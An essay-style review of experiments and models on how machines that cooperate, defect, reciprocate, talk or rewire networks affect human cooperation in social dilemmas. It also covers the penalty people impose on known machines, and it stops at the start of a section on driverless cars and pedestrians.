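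In some experiments, hidden machines have raised cooperation by cooperating themselves, not by defecting. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which a few hidden bots that always cooperated made people in a network more cooperative, especially when the bots were spread out and had many human partners. Groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone. In another experiment, several well-spread hidden bots also failed to improve cooperation, whether they always cooperated or reciprocated.

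Conformity works against the catalyst effect in every game. Someone who follows the majority will defect when machines do, even if cooperating would earn more. In the public goods experiment, people contributed about 1.4 tokens more for every 10 that others had given in the previous round, although the payoffs gave them no reason to.

The minority game suggests that real people follow payoffs only loosely, but it can't be used to estimate their value of K, the strength of imitation in the models, because participants saw others' moves but not their earnings and so could not have copied the better earners. People on a road or a platform can also often see what others do without seeing how much they benefit.

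### What a decisive test would need

A convincing test would compare two games that differ only in whether it pays to cooperate with a defector. The payoffs in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli et al., 2007) would suit this test. In its prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 100 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. In its snowdrift game, defecting earns 100 more against a cooperator and 100 less against a defector, so the tipping point is a 0.5 chance that the other player cooperates.

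Suppose 20 people and 10 always-defecting bots play one of these games, with new anonymous partners in every round so that nobody can reciprocate. Under replicator dynamics, human cooperation should rise from 50 to 75 per cent in the snowdrift game but should not rise in the prisoner's dilemma. If the bots raised cooperation in both games, the change in incentives alone could not explain it.

Some groups should play without bots, some with bots that always cooperate, and some with bots that cooperate half the time. In theory, bots that cooperate half the time leave human cooperation in the snowdrift game unchanged, so they would reveal any effect of the bots' mere presence. The experimenters should assign groups to these conditions at random and keep each bot's probability of cooperating fixed throughout, so that the effects of changing the bots can't be confused with the effects of time.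 They should explain the payoffs plainly and let people play long enough to learn from them.

The number of groups matters more than the number of people. All 20 people in a group influence one another, so each group counts as one independent observation, and a study with 1,000 participants would have only 50.

Experimenters could tell some groups which players are bots and leave others uninformed. In the informed groups, they would need to measure cooperation with people separately from cooperation with bots, since people may yield only to the bots. Showing some groups other players' earnings as well as their moves would help distinguish conformity from copying successful players.

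At the end of the experiment, the experimenters should remove the bots and let people continue with new human partners. If people had been responding only to payoffs, cooperation in the snowdrift game should return to about 50 per cent. If it fell below the rate in groups that never had bots, the bots' defections would have made people less cooperative with each other, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma.

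Researchers also have to record what people earn in all their encounters, including those with bots. With these payoffs, the model predicts that people in the snowdrift game will average 150 points per encounter with or without the 10 defecting bots. If people averaged less with the bots than without them, the bots would have left them poorer.

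## Do people exploit machines that always cooperate?

In a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game, people earn more by defecting against a machine that always cooperates, and the machine will not retaliate. People often forgo that gain when their partner is a person, but they do so less often when they know the partner is a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe this machine penalty as a recurrent finding.

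Two beliefs could produce the penalty. People may cooperate less because they expect the machine to defect and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage. The difference matters to a designer because a record of steady cooperation should persuade mistrustful people to cooperate, while people looking for an easy gain would learn from the same record that defecting is safe.

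### Mistrust or exploitation

In 2021, Karpus and colleagues set out to separate these explanations in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, and in most experiments they predicted the partner's move as well as choosing their own. In the first four experiments, they read that developers were building the AI to reason like a human, and its moves did reproduce the choices of real people.

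Besides the three games described earlier, participants played a *trust game*, in which the players move in turn. The first mover either ends the game, which gives each player 30 points, or cooperates. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover either cooperates too, which gives each player 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first mover with nothing.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
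|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Snowdrift game | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from AI as from a person in every game, but they cooperated less with AI in games where they could gain by defecting against a cooperator. The gap was widest for second movers in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated and so faced no risk of the partner defecting. First movers, who could not exploit anyone, treated AI and human partners alike.

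In the prisoner's dilemma, participants expected slightly less cooperation from AI than from people, so mistrust may have played some part. But if they had expected the same from both, and had otherwise responded as they did, their cooperation rate with AI would have risen by only about 3 percentage points, leaving most of the 13-point gap.

The evidence from the trust game is much stronger than the rest. For the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With the more common two-tailed test, both gaps would fall just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

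Another experiment used a game in which a partner's kindness was unmistakable. The second mover could end the game with a safe payoff or pass the decision back to the first mover, who then either split the money equally or took it all. Passing could not earn the second mover more than the safe payoff and might leave them with nothing. When the partner took this risk, 43 per cent of first movers split the money if the partner was a person, compared with 22 per cent if it was an AI. Those who took everything felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI.

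In the stag hunt, a person who defects against a cooperator earns more than their partner but less than they would by cooperating. Few people did this, so a wish to beat the machine does not explain these results. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may cooperate with one another because each side gives something up, but may not see a machine's programmed cooperation as a sacrifice they should reciprocate.

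The predictions are also relevant to the catalyst effect. In a snowdrift game, people who expect their partner to defect should cooperate more than those who expect cooperation. Across both kinds of partner, 58 per cent of those who expected defection cooperated, compared with 65 per cent of those who expected cooperation. These results show no sign that expecting defection makes people cooperate, although the groups are small and cooperative people may simply expect others to be like them.

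People can cooperate about as often with AI as with humans, yet defect for different reasons. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as humans or AI bots. Participants cooperated 52 per cent of the time with humans and 49 per cent with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But in 40.6 per cent of defections against AI, the participant had expected the partner to cooperate, compared with 29.5 per cent of defections against humans.

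Exploitation rose from about 14 per cent of all choices with humans to 21 per cent with AI, while defection by people who expected defection fell from about 34 to 30 per cent. People took advantage of the AI more often, but they also trusted it slightly more, which partly offset the rise in overall defection.

The labels also gave partners a gender, which affected cooperation more than whether the partner was a machine. People cooperated 55 per cent of the time with AI labelled female and 40 per cent with AI labelled male. They most often exploited AI labelled female and most often mistrusted humans labelled male. Giving a machine a feminine persona may therefore increase cooperation somewhat but also lead more people to exploit it.

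The study that described the encounter at the broken-down truck found this penalty in the United States but not in Japan, where people also felt much the same about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person.

People also don't exploit unconditional cooperators at every opportunity. In Harrell and Traeger's first repeated prisoner's dilemma, people's odds of cooperating were 2.3 times as high with a partner that always cooperated as with one that chose at random, and the gap widened over the rounds. Neither partner could punish a defection, so fear of retaliation doesn't explain the extra cooperation. Some people evidently reciprocate cooperation even when they would lose nothing by defecting.

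### Does it matter who receives the machine's earnings?

People who defect against a machine may reason that nobody gets hurt. If so, they should defect less when a real person receives the machine's earnings. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) tested cooperation with such a machine in a laboratory at Jaume I University in Spain. Participants played one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either other people or an artificial agent acting on behalf of a human.

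In the one-shot games, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human partner. In the repeated games, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate. People therefore exploited the agent even though it earned money for a human. The comparison does not show whether having a human beneficiary made a difference, because testing this would require another group whose agent earned money for nobody.

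The one-shot result is puzzling given the findings of Karpus and colleagues and of *Playing Against the Machine*, a 2026 study of repeated play that describes the penalty as clearest in one-shot games without communication. The beneficiary may have helped in the single encounter because a participant had only one chance to treat a person fairly. In four later experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the trust game, but they may sympathize less with an institution than with an individual.

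*Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a machine that always cooperates. Students in Kunming, China, played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a new opponent in every round. Each player gained 2 points if both cooperated and none if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 4 points and the cooperator lost 2. Some opponents were zealots, who cooperated every time.

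| What participants faced | Human cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Other participants | 14.3% |
| Zealots, without knowing it | 31.3% |
| Opponents they knew always cooperated | 32.8% |
| Bots they knew always cooperated and earned nothing | 17.3% |

People did not exploit an opponent more when told that it would always cooperate. Their cooperation roughly doubled whether or not they were told, even though defecting always gained them 2 points. The increase almost disappeared when they learned that the opponent was a bot that could not receive money.

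That last group learned both that its partner was a bot and that the bot had no human beneficiary, so either fact or both could explain its low rate. The group was also a separate set of 120 students who faced the bots for 15 rounds, whereas the 122 students in the other three conditions switched among those conditions over 90 rounds.

The sharing experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, described earlier, varied the two factors separately. Sharing was 21 percentage points lower with a machine whose earnings went to nobody than with a person, and the missing beneficiary accounted for about 15 of those points. Dividing money is not a social dilemma, but the result suggests that much of the drop among the Kunming students also came from the missing beneficiary. If it did, a machine's owner could reduce exploitation by making clear who loses from it, though the Spanish result suggests that some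 exploitation would remain.

In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, participants did not think that bots want money, but they did think that bots act as if they want it. Some people may therefore treat a bot as having something to lose even when nobody receives its earnings.

In the Kunming experiments, participants who unknowingly met unconditional cooperators ("zealots") in a quarter of their encounters cooperated less than people who met none. When at least half the encounters were with zealots, participants cooperated more. If they knew which opponents were zealots, even a quarter was enough to raise cooperation. Participants had no reason to think the zealots were machines, so machines identified as such might not have the same effect.

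### What happens when the machine says what it is

If people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine, its owner has a reason to hide that it is one. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, measured how much hiding it could gain. They recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half played with a person and half with a bot, and about half of each group was misinformed about which it was. This design separates the effect of how a partner behaves from the effect of what participants are told it is.

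The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection, so it did not cooperate unconditionally. Across all beliefs about their partner, people cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans. Believing the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points.

A bot that passed as human therefore drew more cooperation than a real human did. A bot known to be a bot drew less cooperation than a human early in the game and matched the human only late, because cooperation between people had declined by then. The label made no detectable difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whether the partner had cooperated or defected so far. This fits the Spanish finding of a gap in repeated games but not in one-shot ones.

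The bias persisted despite experience and advice. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this group behaved much like people who hadn't been told. The bots' algorithm, S++, keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, which started at the level of mutual cooperation. The estimate fell as the bots played with people, and fell further when people knew they were playing with bots, which made the algorithm less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. A machine that learns can therefore become less cooperative because people expected to get away with defecting.

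Later work has found ways to reduce the penalty without deceiving anyone. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues ran a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 people (*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, 2025). When players could only reward or only punish one another, they cooperated more with supposed machines, but the penalty remained. It disappeared when players could do both.

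Conversation may help as well. *Playing Against the Machine* cites a 2018 experiment in which scripted messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, to about the level seen between people. It also cites evidence that a response makes people feel less heard once they learn that an AI wrote it. A good reputation seems to help machines less than it helps people. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants were less willing to help bots than to help people with equally good reputations, and saw bots as less deserving.

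The effect of disclosure also depends on what people are told. In one network experiment reviewed in *A new sociology of humans and machines*, people knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. Cooperation rose slightly among the bots' neighbours, with no significant gain across the network. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on experiments in which AI made decisions on people's behalf. Partners who knew this showed less trust, fairness and cooperation, but those who were unsure behaved normally. A general notice that AI may be present could therefore have a smaller effect than a label on each machine. Labels may have little effect in groups where people see only the total contribution, as Mutzner and colleagues found.

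The law limits how far an owner can exploit this. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. It does not require providers to say whether the system will cooperate. The Kunming results suggest that telling people they face an AI helps an owner less than telling them it will cooperate, since people responded well to learning that an opponent always cooperated and badly to learning that it was a bot with nothing to gain.

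Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that a machine cannot ask people for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy of allowing such deception. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but acknowledge that the screen also makes hiring fairer, while disguising a machine may be disrespectful to the people deceived.

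### What the owner pays and what people gain

People's choices in the 2021 experiments allow a rough estimate of how much a machine would lose by always cooperating. The table shows the average points each side would earn with a machine that always cooperates, if people respond as participants did when they expected AI to cooperate. It also shows the averages for a machine that always defects, if people respond as participants did when they expected defection.

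| Game | Machine's disposition | People who cooperate | Person earns | Owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperate | 54% | 84 | 38 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | 16% | 25 | 41 |
| Snowdrift game | Always cooperate | 57% | 83 | 49 |
| Snowdrift game | Always defect | 53% | 11 | 53 |
| Stag hunt | Always cooperate | 91% | 96 | 91 |
| Stag hunt | Always defect | 38% | 31 | 50 |

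On these figures, the owner loses only 3 or 4 points by cooperating in the first two games, while the other person gains about 60 or 70. In the stag hunt, both sides gain. The owner loses more from the machine penalty. If people had treated the AI as they treated human partners they expected to cooperate, the owner of the cooperating machine would have earned about 12 points more in the prisoner's dilemma and 8 more in the snowdrift game.

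These figures probably overstate how much making a machine cooperate increases human cooperation, because people who expect cooperation may be more cooperative to begin with. In this prisoner's dilemma, the owner gains from having the machine cooperate rather than defect only if doing so raises human cooperation by more than 43 percentage points. The difference in the table is 38 points, and the actual effect could be much smaller.

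The Kunming experiment shows how much worse the owner can do. With its payoffs, a machine that always cooperates breaks even only if people cooperate at least half the time, and they cooperated with known bots 17 per cent of the time. At that rate, an owner who received the machine's earnings would have lost about 1.3 points a round. A machine that always defected could not have lost anything. When people did not know their opponents were bots, they cooperated 33 per cent of the time, which would have reduced the owner's loss to about 0.7 points a round.

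People earned about 3.7 points a round from the bots, compared with 0.3 from one another. For each point the owner lost, people would have gained nearly three. Yet they cooperated with the bots only 3 percentage points more often than with other participants, a difference that could be due to chance. In a prisoner's dilemma like this one, a machine that always cooperates greatly increases people's earnings but does little to make them cooperate when they know it is a machine. An owner who cannot sustain the losses needs a machine that gives people a reason to return its cooperation.

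## Do machines that respond to people's conduct work better than fixed ones?

A machine gives people a reason to cooperate if its move depends on theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used, a person playing against any fixed machine earns 30 points more by defecting than by cooperating. But if the machine makes the same move as the person, cooperating earns 70 points and defecting earns 30.

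If a machine matches the person's choice, the person is choosing between the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) and the payoff for mutual defection (P), and R is larger in every social dilemma. But the machine usually has to move before it knows what the person will do. It can base its move on the person's last move, a prediction, a reputation or a promise.

### Samaritans and discriminators

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compared two kinds of machine in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Samaritan* machines cooperate with everyone. *Discriminatory* machines cooperate with people who are about to cooperate and defect against everyone else. If there are y discriminatory machines per person and a share ρ of people cooperate, cooperating is the better choice when

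y(R − P) > ρ(T − R) + (1 − ρ)(P − S).

The left side is what a person gains from the machines by cooperating, and the right side is what the person gives up in encounters with other people. In the prisoner's dilemma of Guo and colleagues, R − P is 1, and the right side rises from 0.2 when nobody cooperates to 0.3 when everybody does. Cooperation can therefore start to spread with just over 20 discriminatory machines per 100 people, and it spreads to everyone with 30. Under replicator dynamics, no number of fixed machines can make cooperation spread.

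Samaritans can still do better than discriminatory machines when imitation is weak, because people copy them, as they copy Guo and colleagues' cooperating machines. A discriminatory machine always defects against a defector, so it never gives that person an example of cooperation to copy. The next table shows how many machines of each kind are needed for everyone to cooperate in the same game, calculated from Booker and colleagues' equations for very large populations.

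| Imitation strength (K) | Samaritan machines per 100 people | Discriminatory machines per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 35 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,909 | 30 |

Booker and colleagues also found that, in populations of 100 people, Samaritans worked better when imitation was weak and discriminatory machines worked better when it was strong. In simulations on networks, Samaritans produced high cooperation when imitation was weak, but did little more than prevent complete defection when it was strong. Discriminatory machines are the less risky choice for a designer who doesn't know how strong imitation is, because the number of machines needed doesn't depend on it. However, they take much longer to work when imitation is weak.

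A one-shot game gives a machine no earlier move to respond to, so the main results assume that discriminatory machines read every person's intention correctly. Mistakes are costly because the machine then defects against cooperators and rewards defectors. If it reads people correctly with probability a, it encourages cooperation only when

a(R − P) > (1 − a)(T − S).

This requires an accuracy above 60 per cent in Guo and colleagues' game and above 71 per cent in Karpus and colleagues' game. A less accurate machine makes defecting more attractive than it would be without the machine. At 90 per cent accuracy, full cooperation in Guo and colleagues' game would require 40 machines per 100 people instead of 30.

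### Machines that copy people in groups

Hintze and Adami applied a similar idea to the public goods game, in simulations with 1,024 players and groups of five. Only machines that copied the player lowered the multiplier at which players began to contribute. When every machine had to contribute, that threshold stayed at about 5, the size of the group. It also stayed there when players could decide how often the machines around them contributed; players set the machines to contribute and kept their own money. A Michigan State University press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, describes this second policy as making the situation worse, but in the simulations it did not change the threshold.

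The arithmetic is short. In a group with k neighbours and a multiplier r, a contribution of 1 returns r/(k + 1) to the person who made it. If a share z of the neighbours are machines that follow the person's example, the contribution brings in zk more, and the return becomes

r(1 + zk) / (k + 1).

A person gains by contributing once their return on each unit contributed exceeds 1. With four neighbours, the multiplier has to exceed 5 if there are no machines, 2.5 if a quarter of the neighbours are machines and about 1.7 if half are. These thresholds don't depend on what the other people in the group do.

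In these simulations, each machine copies one person at a time, and only that person's earnings count in that game. Real groups contain several people, and a machine can't copy them all if they behave differently. Suppose two people and two machines play with a multiplier of 1.6. If both machines copy the same person, that person gets back 1.2 units for each unit they contribute. If the machines instead match the average of the two people, each person gets back only 0.8 units per unit and earns more by contributing nothing.

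This dilution may explain why the matching bot made so little difference in the groups Mutzner and colleagues studied. The bot's later contributions added only about 0.125 to the direct return on each token, so people still lost half of each token they contributed.

### Machines that go by reputation

A machine that has never met a person can consider how that person treated others. *Indirect reciprocity* is cooperation sustained by helping those who have a good reputation. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) models it in a population of 100 that plays the donation game. After each encounter, an observer rates the donor good or bad, and everyone learns the rating. People either always cooperate, always defect or *discriminate*, which means cooperating only with players in good standing. People tend to copy those who earn more,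 while the machines always discriminate.

In Pires and Santos's model, people without machines mostly defected when the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost. Under some rules for assigning reputations, cooperation became high once discriminating machines made up about 5 per cent of the population. When the benefit was only 1.1 times the cost, it took about 15 per cent. The discriminatory machines of Booker and colleagues would have to make up half of all players when the benefit is twice the cost. The main difference is that the people in Pires and Santos's model can learn to discriminate too. A few machines are enough to give discriminating a higher payoff than always defecting, so people start to discriminate and then provide most of the incentive to cooperate themselves.

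The outcome also depends on the *social norm*, the rule by which observers assign reputations. Under *stern judging*, people earn a good reputation by cooperating with good players and defecting against bad ones. Under *simple standing*, only defecting against a good player earns a bad reputation. Both norms let people defect against a defector without losing their good reputation, and under both, a few machines were enough for nearly everyone to cooperate. Under *image scoring*, any defection looks bad, even against a defector, and the machines helped less. *Shunning* gives a bad reputation to anyone who deals with a bad player, whatever they do. Under it, the machines produced high cooperation only if everyone always regarded them as good.

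Fixed machines did badly under all of these norms. Those that always cooperated had little effect on how much people cooperated, and even a small share of machines that always defected destroyed cooperation that people would otherwise have sustained.

When people always regarded the discriminating machines as bad, small numbers of these machines still helped, but larger numbers lowered cooperation, partly because the machines refused to cooperate with one another. Such prejudice is plausible, given the evidence that people are less willing to help a bot than a person with an equally good reputation. Pires and Santos also warn about the ethics of letting automated systems dictate acceptable conduct, and note that declining to cooperate is different from actively defecting.

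### Machines that talk first

Machines that respond to people's conduct do well in these models partly because the modelled people learn from their payoffs to cooperate. Real people may not notice that a machine is responding to them, or may mistake a punishment for hostility. A machine that can talk could explain what it is doing.

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) first compared 25 algorithms across the full range of two-player games in which each player chooses between two moves. A generalized form of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but ranked only about 15th on average across all measures, because it didn't adapt to other games and partners. The learning algorithm S++, which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used in their experiment on disclosure, ranked first or second on every measure.

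S++ starts with a set of strategies. Some aim for a particular division of the gains and punish a partner who departs from it, and another secures the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the partner does. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can achieve. It chooses a strategy that could meet that estimate, follows it for several rounds, and then adjusts the estimate toward what it earned.

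S++ shows that a machine can respond closely to others' conduct and still put its owner first. When it played a copy of itself in a snowdrift game, it first tried to make its partner give way every time, and turned to fair strategies only when that failed. Against a weaker learning algorithm, it kept pressing its partner to give way and earned more than its partner did.

When paired with people, S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds across four games. Crandall and colleagues then created S#, a version that can also send short messages from a fixed list. S# announces what it plans to do under its current strategy and favours strategies that fit its partner's last proposal. These changes doubled mutual cooperation, as described in the previous section. In the final experiment, 66 people played a snowdrift game, a prisoner's dilemma and a third game against S# or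 one another. Messages also doubled cooperation between two people.

S# sent more threats and hateful messages, and less praise, than people did. Many participants could not tell S# from a person. The interface hid who their partner was, so the experiment doesn't show how well S# would do when people know their partner is a machine and cooperate less because of it.

Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people did. S# rarely stopped cooperating once cooperation was established, and it usually did what it had proposed. Many people did stop, which almost always left them worse off, and many failed to keep their word. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S# if they had stuck with cooperation and kept their word as often as S# did.

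### Agents with a sense of fairness

In later experiments, researchers replaced fixed messages with free conversation and told people what they were talking to. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Both players sent two messages before choosing. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10.

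Some participants played with people, and others with agents that ran on GPT-4, a large language model. The agents' instructions differed only in the character they were to play: a *cooperative* one that cared about both players' payoffs, a *selfish* one that cared only about its own, or a *fair* one that cared about both but more about its own. No agent was told when to cooperate or whether to keep a promise. In half of the sessions, participants knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and in the other half they knew only that partners might be either.

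Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as human partners. When people knew what kind of partner they had, they cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents than with humans, and about a full standard deviation less with selfish agents. The pattern was similar when they didn't know. Cooperation with fair agents was 0.11 standard deviations lower than with humans, but with 144 people in each group, the true gap could be as large as about a third of a standard deviation.

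Fair agents are conditional in a loose sense. They could respond to what a person wrote but not to the person's past conduct, because the two had never met. In simulations with other agents, fair agents cooperated less with selfish ones.

People cooperated more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, but they must have earned less on average with fair agents. When an agent cooperates, a person gets 70 points for cooperating and 80 for defecting, compared with 10 and 40 when it defects. Cooperative agents nearly always cooperated, while fair agents sometimes defected and people exploited them less often. When a fair agent broke an agreement that the person kept, the agent gained 10 points and the person lost 60.

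### Does breaking promises help?

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke their promises. On their fitted curve, human cooperation peaks when agents break about 18 per cent of their agreements and is lowest when agents break most of them. They attribute this to the *strong reciprocity* of fair agents, which are willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. People might respect a partner they can't take for granted.

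The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the curve combines all three kinds of agent. Cooperative agents kept their promises, selfish ones often broke them, and fair ones were in between. The peak may just reflect that fair agents did better, which could have other causes, such as how they negotiated. Fair agents reached agreements with people more often than any other partners did, including humans.

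The way breaches are counted could also produce a peak. Someone who reached agreements in all ten rounds could see 10 per cent of them broken, but for someone who reached only three, the lowest possible rate above zero is a third. Low but non-zero rates therefore occur only among people who made many agreements, and those people were probably more inclined to cooperate in the first place.

The experimenters also did not decide at random which agreements the agents would break. Experts who read the agents' reasoning found that when fair agents broke agreements, it was mostly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. What a person wrote could have affected both the agent's decision and the person's own. And because each person had a new partner every round, a breach could change only how that person treated later agents.

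Expectations about other people are a better-supported explanation. Participants who played with fair agents expected more cooperation from other participants than any other group did, and this expectation was the strongest predictor of a person's own cooperation. People who played with cooperative agents were divided over whether others would return the agents' cooperation or exploit it. But Wang and colleagues asked about expectations only after the game, so some people may have assumed that others had acted as they themselves had.

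S# cooperated well with people while usually keeping its word, which also counts against a general benefit from breaking promises. A direct test would use a single kind of agent and randomly choose, after the messages are exchanged, which agreements it breaks. If occasional breaches help, people should cooperate more in the rounds after a breach. Until someone runs such a test, designers have no good reason to build an agent that breaks promises.

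### Machines that change who meets whom

Tit-for-tat works less well when a person deals with several others at once and can't treat them differently. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed people in networks of 16, each with between four and five neighbours on average. In each of 30 rounds, they could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. Without bots, cooperation fell from 65.1 to 36.4 per cent. Giving everyone a bot as an extra neighbour made no material difference, whether it played tit-for-tat or always cooperated.

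The payoffs explain why. A person had 5.4 neighbours on average, including the bot, so cooperating cost about 27 cents a round, while the tit-for-tat bot's reciprocity was worth only 10 cents. Such bots would have to make up half of a person's neighbours for their reciprocity to cover the cost of cooperating. The result is therefore compatible with that of Harrell and Traeger, whose participants had a tit-for-tat bot as their only partner and afterwards cooperated more with someone new.

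Other bots in the experiment always cooperated and, in each round, offered their human neighbour a chance to make or break a tie with someone else in the network. People could ignore the offer.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change of tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
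| A chance to cut a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The study involved 1,024 people, but each row covers only eight groups, or 128 people. The groups whose bots offered to cut ties to defectors happened to start low, which makes their rise look larger. Their final cooperation rate was still 43 percentage points higher than that of groups without bots. Random offers produced a gain of about 32 points, so most of the improvement may come from giving people more chances to change partners, and the rest from directing those chances at defectors.

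Offering people new ties to cooperators did harm because defectors got the offers too and gained more people to exploit. The same offers helped when a bot made them only to cooperators. In a second experiment, a single bot with five ties cut its ties to defectors and formed ties with cooperators. It suggested that those cooperators drop any neighbour who defected, or link to another cooperator if they had none. The bot substantially raised cooperation among 16 people.

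Shirado and Christakis told some groups which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from bots, and the bots' offers to cut ties to defectors still worked in those groups. People may mind less that they are dealing with a machine when it advises them about other people than when it asks for their cooperation.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) built a *social planner*, a neural network that takes the players' whole network of ties as input and recommends which ties to make or break. The planner does not play the game itself, and people can refuse its recommendations. The researchers trained it by trial and error with simulated players whose behaviour matched data from real people, then tested it on groups of 16 people over 15 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the earlier experiment.

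Cooperation began at about 70 per cent and ended at 77.7 per cent with the planner, 57.0 per cent with random recommendations and 42.8 per cent with fixed ties. It ended at 61.2 per cent with a rule modelled on Shirado and Christakis's approach, which separates cooperators from defectors and links cooperators to one another. Here that approach slowed the decline in cooperation but did not reverse it, so the rise to 79.4 per cent in the earlier study may depend on details of its set-up, such as its longer games.

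The planner treated defectors more gently. In early rounds it often recommended ties between defectors and cooperators, but it increasingly recommended cutting those ties as the game went on. It almost always advised defectors to separate from one another. As a result, defectors moved to the edge of the network and had few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators under the planner. So people did not cooperate to earn more, whereas in the models of discriminatory machines they do. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part. Conformity weakens the catalyst effect, but it would encourage cooperation under the planner because defectors mostly see others cooperating.

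A simple rule can achieve this without a neural network. McKee and colleagues wrote one that imitates the planner. For example, the chance that it recommends cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector rises from 4.8 per cent in the first round to 72.2 per cent in the last. With 224 new participants, the rule worked as well as the planner. Cooperation fell under two other rules that did not depend on how people behaved, even though their networks were at least as densely connected. More recent work, such as *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), trains planners to divide up a shared resource instead of recommending ties, but tests them only on simulated players.

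A planner that controls who is connected to whom has considerable power. Shirado and Christakis caution that tightly knit clusters could encourage groupthink and echo chambers. McKee and colleagues ask who should direct and fund such planners, and argue that the communities they affect must be able to steer, resist or withdraw from them.

### What each disposition requires

A machine that always cooperates or always defects needs no information about people. Every alternative needs something that a designer may not have.

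| Disposition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Repeated meetings, and memory of each person's last move | The person has many other partners and must treat them all alike |
| Learning with messages (S#) | Many rounds with the same person, and messages both sides understand | It exploits partners who give in |
| Discriminatory | An accurate prediction of the person's next move | Too many errors make defecting more attractive |
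| Copying people in a group | Knowledge of each person's contribution, and enough machines | Matching the group's average weakens the incentive |
| Going by reputation | A way to identify people, and a reliable public record | The social norm punishes those who refuse to help defectors |
| Fair, with conversation | Fluent language, and time to talk before each choice | People lose heavily when it breaks a promise |
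| Changing ties | Knowledge of who cooperated, and power to offer or cut ties | Links to defectors expose cooperators to exploitation |

An online marketplace has accounts, transaction records and control over which buyers and sellers find each other, so its designers could use almost any of these rules. A machine that meets an anonymous stranger once can't use memory or reputation, and it may have no time to talk. It has to predict what the stranger will do or behave the same way toward everyone.

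## How does the choice arise for driverless cars?

Most people a driverless car encounters are people it has not encountered before. When its path crosses a pedestrian's, the two are in a snowdrift game, because both lose most if neither gives way. For safety, designers commonly program cars to always give way to pedestrians.

### A car that always stops

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied the game of chicken to crosswalks. A pedestrian weighs the time lost by waiting against the risk that the driver will not stop. If waiting costs w, being hit costs D and the driver fails to stop with probability p, the pedestrian does better to cross when

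p < w / D.

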